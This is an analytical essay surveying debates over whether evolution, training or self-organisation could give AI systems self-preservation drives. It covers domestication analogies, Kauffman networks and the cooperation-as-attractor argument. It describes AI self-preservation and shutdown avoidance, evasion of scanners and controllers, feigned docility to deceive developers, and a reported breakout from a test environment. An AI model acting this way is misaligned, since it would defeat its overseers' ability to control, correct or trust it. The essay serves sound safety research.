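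Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control on copying will select for ways around it. Antibiotics select for resistance in the same way, by killing vulnerable bacteria and leaving resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose there are 10,000 unauthorised copies of a program, and ten of them have a quirk that hides them from a scanner. The scanner deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. About 100 ordinary copies and ten hidden copies remain, so the share of hidden copies has risen from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions, a second scan raises the share to about 91 per cent. A scanner that deleted only half the ordinary copies would raise the share to 0.2 per cent on the first scan. The better scanner selects more strongly for evasion, although it leaves far fewer copies.

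The example assumes that some copies can already evade the scanner. If none can, strict control reduces the number of copies in which a useful quirk might appear, and may eliminate the program before one does. People eradicated smallpox, for instance, even though viruses evolve. The warning therefore applies most strongly to large, varied populations that can recover quickly. Müller and colleagues respond by recommending central human control over replication, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes as "absolute and complete". Their proposals include requiring human approval before a system can run copies of itself and checking where adapters and merged models came from.

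### Danger before general intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues, as quoted by Boudry, call this an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important threshold may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve towards greater complexity.

On this view, an organism doesn't have to be more intelligent than its victim to harm it. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. A population can also cause harm without attacking anyone. When cyanobacteria began producing oxygen, they transformed the atmosphere and made much of the Earth hostile to earlier organisms. AI systems use resources that people need, so systems that copied themselves efficiently could eventually divert too many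 of those resources.

These comparisons show that selection can produce dangerous things without intelligence, but not how soon this could happen with AI. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper acknowledged in April 2026 that people still maintain AI systems, that open-ended self-improvement occurs only in restricted test environments, and that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which models had copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They said this was not yet a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

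It is also unclear how to recognise the change from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators need a measurable threshold. For example, people would control only some of the copying if a company chose which model to release, but thousands of users modified it and their programs automatically selected which versions to keep.

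### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make the stronger claim that an AI able to keep itself going without people would drift towards whatever its machinery needed, even if it had no rivals and regardless of what its designers intended. *The convergent dynamic we missed* calls this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the system's physical material. It would result from selection among all the system's components, including those without goals, which distinguishes it from instrumental convergence.

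On this view, selection can act even within a single AI, because the AI is a population of parts. The argument concerns machinery that could run its own mines, factories, power stations and data centres. Its parts would wear out, so other parts would have to build replacements. Manufacturing always introduces small physical differences, and the system's software would change as it learned. Some variants would do more than others to keep the surrounding machinery working or help it produce more parts, and those variants would become more common over time.

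The machinery's designers could include a controller to detect and correct harmful changes. Ellen argues that the controller would eventually fail because it could track only a small fraction of the effects that the machinery's parts have on the world, while selection would respond to all of them. If the controller limited the machinery's growth, selection would also favour variants that escaped the controller.

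Ellen expects the machinery to make the Earth more suitable for itself and less suitable for people. Hardware can survive a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people, and producing it takes extreme conditions, such as the temperature of around 1,400 °C needed to melt silicon. Ellen thinks this process would kill everyone within hundreds of years at most, but has not calculated how fast the selection would work.

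The main objection is that a capable AI could prevent the variation that selection requires. It could store several copies of its goals and correct any copy that differed from the majority. Suppose it keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million. The AI could keep adding copies until it expected no uncorrected errors for as long as it planned to operate.

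In the Price equation, if every part of the system has the same goal, the covariance between goals and fitness is zero. If copying is also perfect, the transmission term is zero too, so the goal doesn't change. The hardware could still evolve.

Ellen accepts that a system can correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. But she argues that a self-sufficient AI could not keep all its software fixed, because it would have to keep learning about a changing world, and new software would have no correct version to be compared with. Even unchanged software could have different effects when connected to new hardware or used in new conditions. Critics reply that an AI could update its beliefs about the world while keeping its goals fixed, and could design its hardware with enough redundancy to resist drift. Some accept that drift might eventually occur but suspect it would be too slow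 to notice before the Sun dies.

Ellen also argues that evolution would occur if just one of the system's quadrillions of variants had some advantage. But a variant with an advantage does not necessarily spread. In the earlier example, resistant systems left 10 per cent more copies than others, and retraining one in ten of those copies was enough to make resistance decline. Similarly, self-sufficient machinery would drift from its original goals only if harmful variants spread faster than the system could find and correct them. Nobody has measured either rate, since no such machinery exists yet.

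## The view that human-directed selection produces compliant systems

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is more like dog breeding than like the evolution of wolves. Wolves and lapdogs both evolved under Lewontin's three conditions, but people decided which dogs would breed and often chose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may well meet Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks says, but deny that this is a reason to expect the systems to be selfish.

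Boudry and Friederich use "selfish AI" to mean one whose unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. Self-preservation is then a final goal in the sense used here. They set instrumental convergence aside, so their argument does not cover a chess robot that protects itself only to keep playing.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

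Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from a later book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members reproduce. A population's position shows how closely it resembles the clearest cases of evolution by natural selection. In those cases, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but not perfect, and individuals succeed because of their own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. Empires are another, since one may outgrow its rivals without having anything that counts as offspring.

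AI development differs from the clearest cases in several ways:

| Dimension | Clearest Darwinian cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Partly deliberate changes by engineers who can predict some of the effects |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including those of rival companies |
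| What determines which variants multiply | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

Some of these differences are not reassuring. Boudry and Friederich say that when AI systems exchange parts, their lines of descent become so tangled that natural selection "loses traction", whereas Müller and colleagues expect such exchange to speed up evolution, as it can in bacteria.

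Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the last row. Even if every change to an AI system were random, people could still choose which of the resulting systems spread. They accept that biologists need not separate natural from artificial selection, but think that Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". In their view, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI will evolve, then draws a conclusion that holds only where nobody directs the selection.

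### Control over reproduction

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems currently meet this definition. People decided to develop and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best, but people still decide when to start, change or stop them.

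Because breeders control which animals reproduce, they can select against traits that would be useful in the wild. People often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Developers likewise have reason to select against AI systems that show signs of deceiving people or seeking dominance.

Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The army would still control the systems' reproduction, and the systems might be extremely dangerous to an enemy without ever resisting an order to shut down.

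An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that explaining selfishness this way risks circularity, because the AI would already need to be somewhat selfish to have a reason to pretend. A properly Darwinian explanation would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect that to happen.

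The reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selection could still spread feigned docility that first arose in another way. An AI whose only final goal was to count grains of sand might also feign docility if it expected its developers to give it a different goal otherwise, yet it would not be selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense. If planning produced a few such systems and developers failed to detect them, selection could then make them common.

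### Why a ruthless market may reward docility

Hendrycks expects competition to push developers towards systems that are harder to control. Boudry and Friederich think this depends on what customers, regulators and courts reward. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the airline had to pay costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy has likewise become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting accidents and waste, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

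These examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich add the condition that either buyers want safety or regulation and liability make companies provide it. They also discuss two ways AI may be harder to regulate.

Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI has so many uses that nobody can list in advance every way it might cause harm. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system will also have to satisfy many different tests and requirements, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness.

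Neural networks are also opaque, and engineers understand them much less well than they understand aeroplanes. But for most of history, breeders also worked without understanding the mechanism, since they knew nothing about genes. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich conclude that this kind of selection is risky, but is not blind in the way that favours selfishness.

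That is a good answer if the surprises are unrelated to what people select for, but it is weaker if resistance to shutdown tends to come with capability, which customers do select for. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for strength for decades, and they are no harder to control now that they easily beat the best human players. However, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, so no amount of skill at chess would lead it to try to stop people from unplugging it. They expect developers to build systems that have this understanding, because such systems will be more powerful, and chess programs are little evidence of how controllable those systems would be.

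### What Boudry and Friederich grant to Hendrycks

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations without human supervision, some would seek dominance, protect themselves and aggressively resist being switched off. They quote an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military walls off a huge area of jungle containing millions of robots and a factory. The robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

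Domesticated animals "go feral" when they escape human control over their reproduction. An AI could do the same by copying itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, but it would evolve only if the copies varied. Its evolution might not be blind, because a sufficiently intelligent AI might plan its own successors. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think that an AI directing its own development would select more blindly than people do. But even a far-sighted AI might have no reason to select for docility towards people.

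They therefore come close to saying that open selection is sufficient for the drives, given enough generations, while denying that selection in general is. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* adds that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. This would make selection necessary for the drives unless someone designs them in. Boudry's paper with Friederich cannot support that claim, because it does not examine whether a system could acquire the drives by reasoning about its goals.

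### What developers select

The engineer Eric Drexler independently reached a similar view of AI as something like a domestic animal. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) examines more closely what selection acts on. In biology, it acts on whole organisms. Every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation had to come before everything else.

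Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on smaller or more abstract things. Training favours parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that reduce errors on its tasks. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these choices is aimed at the system's own persistence.

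Failure also has different effects in evolution and in training. An animal that dies young affects later generations only by leaving no descendants. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error, so even the errors of a useless intermediate version help determine how to improve it.

It may be unclear what would be trying to survive. A modern application can call on dozens of models for one task and stop running them when the task is done. Copies of a deployed system can also share what each has learned, so the knowledge persists even though no individual copy does. Drexler thinks this kind of development produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role but has no goals of its own between tasks.

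Drexler also points out that Bostrom's argument concerns systems that pursue final goals. A model that can reason about goals does not necessarily act on any. Training a system to win a game, for instance, does not give it the goal of playing often, or at all.

But training can reward something that nobody named as a target. Suppose an agent trained by reinforcement learning earns a reward for each task it finishes, and can sometimes avoid an interruption that would stop it finishing. Training will tend to strengthen whatever makes it avoid interruptions, even though survival appears nowhere in the objective. Drexler allows for such cases, which he calls "contingent agency", and lists several possible sources, including reinforcement learning, imitation of human behaviour, and economic pressure on AI systems or the companies that run them. He claims that developers can address these risks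 by changing the training, the design or the rules, whereas a drive that the whole system depended on would be much harder to remove.

Drexler does not think that selection for usefulness makes AI safe. Social media algorithms select posts that hold people's attention, and their success at this has produced addiction and polarization. An AI that was very good at giving people what they appeared to want could harm their judgement and independence even if it had no drive to preserve itself.

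### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry first responded to Müller and colleagues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a month after their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). On 2 July, *PNAS* published Boudry's letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a reply. In the letter, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's assessment of how close AI is to it "overstated".

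The letter condenses *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which answers the objection that open models have too many users for anyone to control their evolution. Medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with different aims, and Boudry thinks this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. The essay also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues thought it was starting to resemble an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that an agent's chance of producing successors depends largely on how it scores on coding tests chosen by people.

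In their reply, Müller and colleagues repeated that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and added that making a system more useful may make it less controllable. They argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. This leverage could help the systems gain further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with inherited variation, and so lead to uncontrolled evolution. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes experts consider possible.

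In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The argument about precaution concerns how to act under uncertainty and does not help establish what would cause the drives.

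Boudry also pointed out that for thousands of years breeders judged dogs by their outward traits. That shows such selection can work, but not that it can rule out rare disasters. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Because every copy of the model shares the fault, it could harm many more people than one bad-tempered dog could.

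The two sides also disagreed about what deception is. Müller and colleagues attributed to Boudry the idea that deception emerges from training, but Boudry says that training produces only the appearance of it. A moth with misleading wing markings does not intend to deceive, yet the genes for those markings become more common when predators are fooled by them. Boudry sees no such feedback for a language model, because once it is in use, its propagation does not depend on whether it misleads anyone.

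The view that human-directed selection produces compliant systems is too strong. Developers choose which models to keep and build on partly by test performance and user approval, so a model that misled its testers or flattered its users could have more successors. Boudry notes that companies retrain models that deceive, which lowers the fitness of deceptive variants, but they can do this only when they notice the deception. Whether deception spreads depends on how often it helps a model and how often developers catch it.

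### How far the comparison with animals holds

Biologists disagree about whether human control defines domestication. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* separates definitions based on conditions, such as control over breeding, from definitions based on outcomes, the traits that many domestic species share. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control, but they predict an outcome, docility. Fighting dogs show that people can control breeding without producing, or even wanting, docility.

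Animals can also be plainly domestic without being under human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) report in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that 76 to 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. Free-living cats, goats and pigs thrive in many places despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilize them, and free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States. Lord and colleagues propose calling a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that people have created.

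By that definition, an AI that copied itself from one data centre to another against its owners' wishes would still be domestic, because it would depend on people for electricity and hardware. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to keep a population under control.

Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition makes bed bugs domestic and excludes racehorses. Kohl proposes instead that a population is undergoing domestication if it provides something people use and evolves to provide more of it, whether breeders or natural selection cause the change. On this view, useful traits can evolve without anyone intending them.

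The comparison may also understate the case for compliant AI. Breeding made dogs less aggressive towards people, but it did not remove the drives they inherited from wolves, such as looking for food and avoiding danger. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so developers would not have to remove an inherited survival drive, although they may have to deal with one learned from human text. However, dog breeding has no parallel to the danger that Müller and colleagues see in selecting AI for intelligence.

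One reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that feral dogs still resemble their domestic ancestors and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that escaped might similarly remain docile at first. This would give people some time to respond, though how much would depend on how quickly the systems multiplied and changed.

### Signs that people had lost control of copying

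A system that can copy itself has not necessarily escaped human control, because people may still decide what happens to the copies. Rana and Singh suggest checking whether an AI and its surroundings contain a complete evolutionary loop. They list five properties to assess:

- The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
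- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, retraining or merging.
- Some variants do better than others, for example by earning more, holding users' attention or evading detection.
- The system has access to an environment such as the web, cloud computing or a robot.

Many commercial systems could have several of these properties while people still decided which versions to keep. Attempts to stop a version from spreading would show whether people had lost control. If an unauthorised copy ran on a stolen account until the account's owner deleted it, people would have lost control briefly, but no new population would have formed. If its copies kept making more copies faster than people could find them, and passed on differences that affected how well they spread, they would be under open selection.

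A reader of *What Does AI Want?* argued that a recent incident had already blurred this boundary. By the reader's account, a system running OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, hacked the AI model host Hugging Face, and set up a swarm of short-lived environments to avoid detection. That would show a serious loss of control over the system's actions, but it would show a loss of control over its evolution only if some instances left lasting successors that inherited their differences.

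Investigators would need records of ancestry to tell whether people still controlled selection. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep such records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and give each variant a signature that they can revoke. An unauthorised active copy would then be a warning. A series of unauthorised descendants that kept running after developers revoked them would be much stronger evidence that people no longer decided which systems reproduced.

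## The view that self-organisation produces the drives, or something like them

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich disagree about what selection will do to AI, but all three treat selection as the main thing to understand. Stuart Kauffman has long argued that biologists give it too much credit. In his view, much of the order in living things comes from the way their parts interact, and selection then works on order that is already there. Artificial systems might likewise come to maintain themselves without any planning or history of competition, because complicated systems tend to settle into self-maintaining patterns.

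### Networks that settle down by themselves

In 1969 Kauffman introduced a simple model of how genes regulate one another. Each gene is a node that is either on (1) or off (0), and all the nodes update at the same time. Each node has a fixed rule that determines its next state from the current states of a few other nodes. Kauffman chose the connections and rules at random.

Real gene circuits serve a function. For example, the circuit that the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod studied makes the enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and no better food is available. Kauffman's model includes genes that switch each other on and off, but it leaves out this adaptation to the environment, as the notebook *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* points out.

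For example, suppose a network has three nodes with these rules:

- A is on next if B and C are both on now.
- B is on next if A or C is on now.
- C is on next if A or B is on now.

The network has eight possible states, written here in the order A, B, C.

| State now | Next state | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | Stays at 000 |
| 001 | 010 | Alternates between 001 and 010 |
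| 010 | 001 | Alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 011 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | Stays at 111 |

Every network of this kind must end up in a fixed state or a repeating cycle. It has a finite number of states, and each leads to exactly one next state, so it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats the same sequence from then on. Researchers call any such state or cycle an attractor, even if a small disturbance would end it for good. In the example, changing any one node at 000 moves the network permanently to a different attractor, and so does changing any one node during the alternating cycle. But if we change any one node at 111, the network returns to 111 within two steps.

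So if someone switches A off, it comes back on, although none of the rules is about staying on and the network never competed with others. But the lecture notes *Self-Organization and Emergent Complex Behavior* explain that a system like this cannot leave its set of attractors unless something changes its parameters. In living things, selection can make such changes, so it can still have a large role even if Kauffman is right.

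### How many attractors there are

Kauffman suggested that each attractor of a genetic network might correspond to a type of cell, so it mattered how many attractors a large network would have. He concentrated on networks with two inputs per node, which are on the border between orderly and chaotic behaviour. In his simulations, the number of attractors seemed to grow as the square root of the number of nodes. A network of 10,000 nodes would then have about 100 attractors, even though it has 2^10,000 possible states and its connections are random.

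The estimate was far too low. Kauffman had followed at most 200 random starting states per network and counted the attractors they reached, which misses attractors that few starting states lead to. Another team followed 1,000 and found that the number of attractors grew roughly linearly with the number of nodes. Kauffman and Joshua Socolar then revised the estimate to faster than linear (*Insights from number theory into the critical Kauffman model with connectivity one*, 2023). *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks* (Samuelsson and Troein, 2003) proved that the average number grows faster than any power of the number of nodes.

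Their proof counts cycles of each length separately. The shortest cycle is a state that leads to itself. In a random network of *N* nodes, each of the 2^*N* states has a 1 in 2^*N* chance of leading to itself, so there is one such state on average, however large the network is. For each longer cycle length, the average number of cycles grows roughly as a power of *N*. The power is 1/3 for cycles of two or three steps, 1 for four or five, 7/3 for six and 3 for seven, and it rises without limit as cycles get longer. The average number of cycles of all lengths combined therefore grows faster than any fixed power of *N*.

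Samuelsson and Troein also showed that the square root had come from following too few starting states. With only 100 per network, their results matched it remarkably well, but the curve became steeper as they followed more. *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) proves that, in a simpler version of the model with one input per node, the number of attractors grows as (2/√e)^*N*, or about 21 per cent for each extra node.

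This correction weakens the square-root law more than it weakens Kauffman's general claim. Most of the attractors that the early simulations missed can be reached from only a very few starting states, so a network that starts at random will still tend to end up in one of the others. A bigger problem for an account of the drives is that nothing in the model makes an attractor useful. The state 111 is stable, but it doesn't help the network obtain anything, and a network with different rules would settle into a different pattern.

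### Springs that give way

A system that became better at something without selection would come closer to supporting this view. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, a simulated set of weights connected by springs.

Each spring has a natural length *l* and resists being stretched or squashed. If its two weights are a distance *r* apart, the spring stores energy equal to ½*k*(*r* − *l*)², where *k* is its stiffness. The weights move until no small movement would lower the total energy. Usually no arrangement puts every spring at its natural length, so some stay stretched or squashed. The weights may come to rest in many different arrangements, depending on where they started.

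Real springs also get a little longer if you hold them stretched for long enough. In the simulation, *l* moves towards *r* at a rate proportional to the difference between them, but much more slowly than the weights move.

Buckley and colleagues arbitrarily picked one resting arrangement of a network of 15 weights and left the network there while the springs adjusted. Afterwards, more than 98 per cent of random starting positions led back to that arrangement. The springs had acquired a sort of memory of it, though it was no better than many others.

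They also repeatedly disturbed a network of 300 weights. Each disturbance scrambled the weights' positions but not the springs' lengths. The weights then had time to settle, while the springs adjusted only slightly before the next disturbance. The springs therefore adjusted a little to each of many arrangements, and eventually the network settled into very few different arrangements.

To test whether these arrangements were good, the team put the original springs back and let the weights settle again. The energy was then lower than any the original network had reached from the same starting positions. In eight of ten runs, it was more than three standard deviations below the original average. The median was 3.4 standard deviations below, and a normal distribution produces a value that low about once in 3,000 draws.

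Part of the explanation is that low-energy arrangements tend to be reached from more starting positions, so the network visits them more often and the springs adjust to them most. That alone would only make the network more likely to repeat its best results. It also found better arrangements than any it had visited before, because each spring adjusts to the distance between one pair of weights. Together, the adjusted springs can favour a new arrangement that shares many distances with earlier ones.

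The method also worked when a separate set of springs, which could not change length, represented the problem. The team added weaker springs that could change length. These guided the weights to unusually good solutions and eventually stopped exerting any force. In a version where each variable had only two possible values, eight of ten runs beat the average by more than four standard deviations.

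Buckley and colleagues call this process natural induction. They count it as adaptation because the network does better than it would by settling into the nearest stable state, and it improves with experience. Nothing in the network reproduces or competes to survive. If they are right, some kinds of adaptation do not require selection.

Buckley and colleagues also say that the disturbances must come often enough for the network to visit a representative range of arrangements, but not so often that it has no time to settle. The problem must also have a structure that the springs can capture. The examples all involve constraints between pairs of things, which suits springs, and it is easy to construct problems that the process cannot solve. Buckley and colleagues do not say that suitable conditions are common in nature. In a later paper, *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), Watson, Levin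 and Lewens suggest that natural induction and natural selection might work together, with selection sometimes preserving adaptations that induction had found.

None of this amounts to a survival drive. The network becomes better at relieving the strain in its springs, which does not help it last longer or obtain energy. It improves only because something keeps disturbing it. Without disturbance, it would stay in the first arrangement it reached.

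*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) proposes something closer to resource acquisition. It gives a general argument that matter under a strong, time-varying force should tend to pass through organised states that are exceptionally reliable at absorbing and releasing energy from that particular force. The argument does not require self-copying or natural selection. But absorbing energy counts as acquiring a resource in Omohundro's sense only if the energy serves some further goal.

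Whether these processes work without selection depends partly on how broadly we define selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, treats Lewontin's conditions as only one way for selection to build up complexity, and looks for explanations that would also cover systems without ordinary populations or reproduction. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, present a computer model of such a case. A broader definition makes it easier to claim that selection is necessary for the drives, but the claim then rules out less. The springs would still be hard to count as selection, because each spring changes in the direction that relieves its strain, so there are no random variants to select from.

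### What a system needs in order to last

An essay posted online in April 2026 starts from what any lasting system requires. It uses constructor theory, an approach to physics developed by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto that concerns which transformations are possible and which are not. The author argues that a system that keeps itself going for longer than its parts would last unaided needs three things:

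- A stored recipe, such as DNA or the weights of an AI model, in a digital form that the system can copy accurately.
- Resources from outside, and somewhere to put its waste.
- Repair, including repair of whatever does the repairing. If the part that carries out maintenance can do only so many jobs before it fails, something must protect it, fix it or replace it.

These correspond roughly to keeping one's goals, acquiring resources and self-preservation. The author concludes that physics requires them of any self-maintaining system, whether or not it plans.

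The author does not infer that such a system will resist human control. Bacteria meet all three requirements, and a self-repairing ecosystem might too. Any system that lasts must meet the requirements, but it doesn't follow that the system will try to last or do anything to someone who tries to stop it. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* identified a similar gap in arguments about planning.

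The three requirements imply little, because a data centre, its staff and the model it runs together meet them all, and the staff can still turn the model off. The data centre stores the model's weights on disks, takes in electricity and gives off heat, and technicians replace the disks that fail. The author likewise describes current AI and the people around it as a combined system that already has these features, and thinks the important question is when AI will take over its own maintenance.

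One proposal for distinguishing a bacterium from a dangerous AI is to count how many different sets of future tasks a system must keep available as it maintains itself. A high count might indicate a more flexible system, but it would not show whether the system would act against someone who tried to make some of those tasks unavailable.

The author leaves out the full mathematics, calling it long and not very interesting, and admits that the whole argument could be wrong. Constructor theory is also contested, partly because physicists are unsure what new predictions it makes. The point that lasting systems need upkeep doesn't depend on the theory, but it doesn't explain why any particular system would have a drive to provide that upkeep. Selection could help explain this. If thousands of systems were left to run and most broke down, those still running would mostly be the ones that kept themselves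 in repair.

### Rivers and thirsty animals

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen also begins with systems that maintain themselves, but concludes that language models have no drives of their own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces drives to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own components. A cell, for example, keeps rebuilding its proteins and membranes, and dies if it stops.

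A living thing, like a river, a flame or a hurricane, lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. But a river that dries up in a drought does nothing to find more water, whereas a thirsty animal may walk a long way to a water hole, and a plant sends its roots deeper. Gravity drives the river from outside. Heylighen argues that organisms have evolved an internal drive to keep the flow going, because those that failed to do so died out.

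Selection also gave organisms ways to avoid fatal mistakes. An animal that tastes a bitter berry, for example, can spit it out before being poisoned. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they reject a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal. Even a bacterium has one, which makes it change direction when the concentration of food around it falls.

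On this account, self-organisation provides something to maintain, and selection produces the disposition to maintain it. Heylighen thinks language models lack both. They produce answers for people and do not produce their own components. If the electricity fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff and equipment have to restore the supply. People also select models for usefulness, and Heylighen expects this to make the models submissive and inclined to flatter. He adds that the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant among countless possibilities, prevents any system from pursuing instrumental goals in the way Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

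The river is a good counterexample to the idea that any self-organised system will develop drives. But the argument is less convincing as a reason why language models could not have drives. It shows that models lack the history that gave animals a survival drive, which leaves open whether they could get one another way. Heylighen accepts that models absorb human values from text, and expects these to be mostly ethical because authors usually write what their readers find acceptable. However, the same texts describe many people who want to stay alive, and most readers find that acceptable too.

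Selecting for usefulness could also reward staying in operation, as in the earlier example of an agent that learns to avoid interruptions. Such an agent would not need to produce its own components.

Heylighen allows that systems other than biological organisms could have drives, and suggests simulating how self-producing networks form and evolve. But he thinks nobody is ready to build such a network that is as autonomous and adaptive as a living thing. Giving a language model a robot body would not be enough, because the robot would still be made mostly of inert material and need little except electricity. Heylighen therefore comes close to saying that a genuine survival drive requires both selection and a self-producing system for it to act on.

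### Is cooperation the attractor?

Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, proposed that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning that intelligent systems tend to settle into behaving ethically. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Waser argued that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals. They replied that this holds only while a system gains more from trade than from force.

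The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases a similar claim on biology. It draws on Levin's work on how cells cooperate to form tissues and organs, and on his account of cancer as a cell that has become disconnected from the larger system and acts only for itself. The author compares Bostrom's paperclip-making AI to a cancer and argues that cooperation is the stable attractor in complex adaptive systems and that such selfishness is a rare exception. The author also argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) descended from language models would carry human values learned from its training texts.

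Cooperation and selfishness can both be stable. Suppose pairs of players meet for ten rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Some players never cooperate. Others cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move.

Two copiers get 30 points each, and two selfish players get 10 each. When a copier meets a selfish player, the copier gets 9 and the selfish player 14. If *x* is the share of copiers, a copier averages 9 + 21*x* points and a selfish player 10 + 4*x*. Copiers do better only if *x* is greater than 1/17, or about 6 per cent. If players gradually switch to whichever strategy is earning more, the population ends up cooperating if it starts above this threshold and selfish if it starts below.

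Cooperation therefore has the much larger basin of attraction in this game. But if each pair meets for only one round, selfish players always do better, and cooperation is no longer an attractor. An AI powerful enough to take what it wanted and never deal with people again would be more like a player in the one-round game.

The comparison with cells has a similar weakness. The cells in a body are nearly identical genetically, and most can pass on their genes only by helping the whole body reproduce. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to favour bodies that suppress cancer. An AI and the people around it have no such shared line of descent. Cooperation within a group is also weak evidence of how the group treats outsiders, since a lion's cells work together and the lion still eats zebras.

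The essay's author lists evidence that would count against the claim, including experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems cooperated less with one another, or a model trained on human text that developed truly alien goals and kept them as it became more capable.

### Returning to a state and trying to survive

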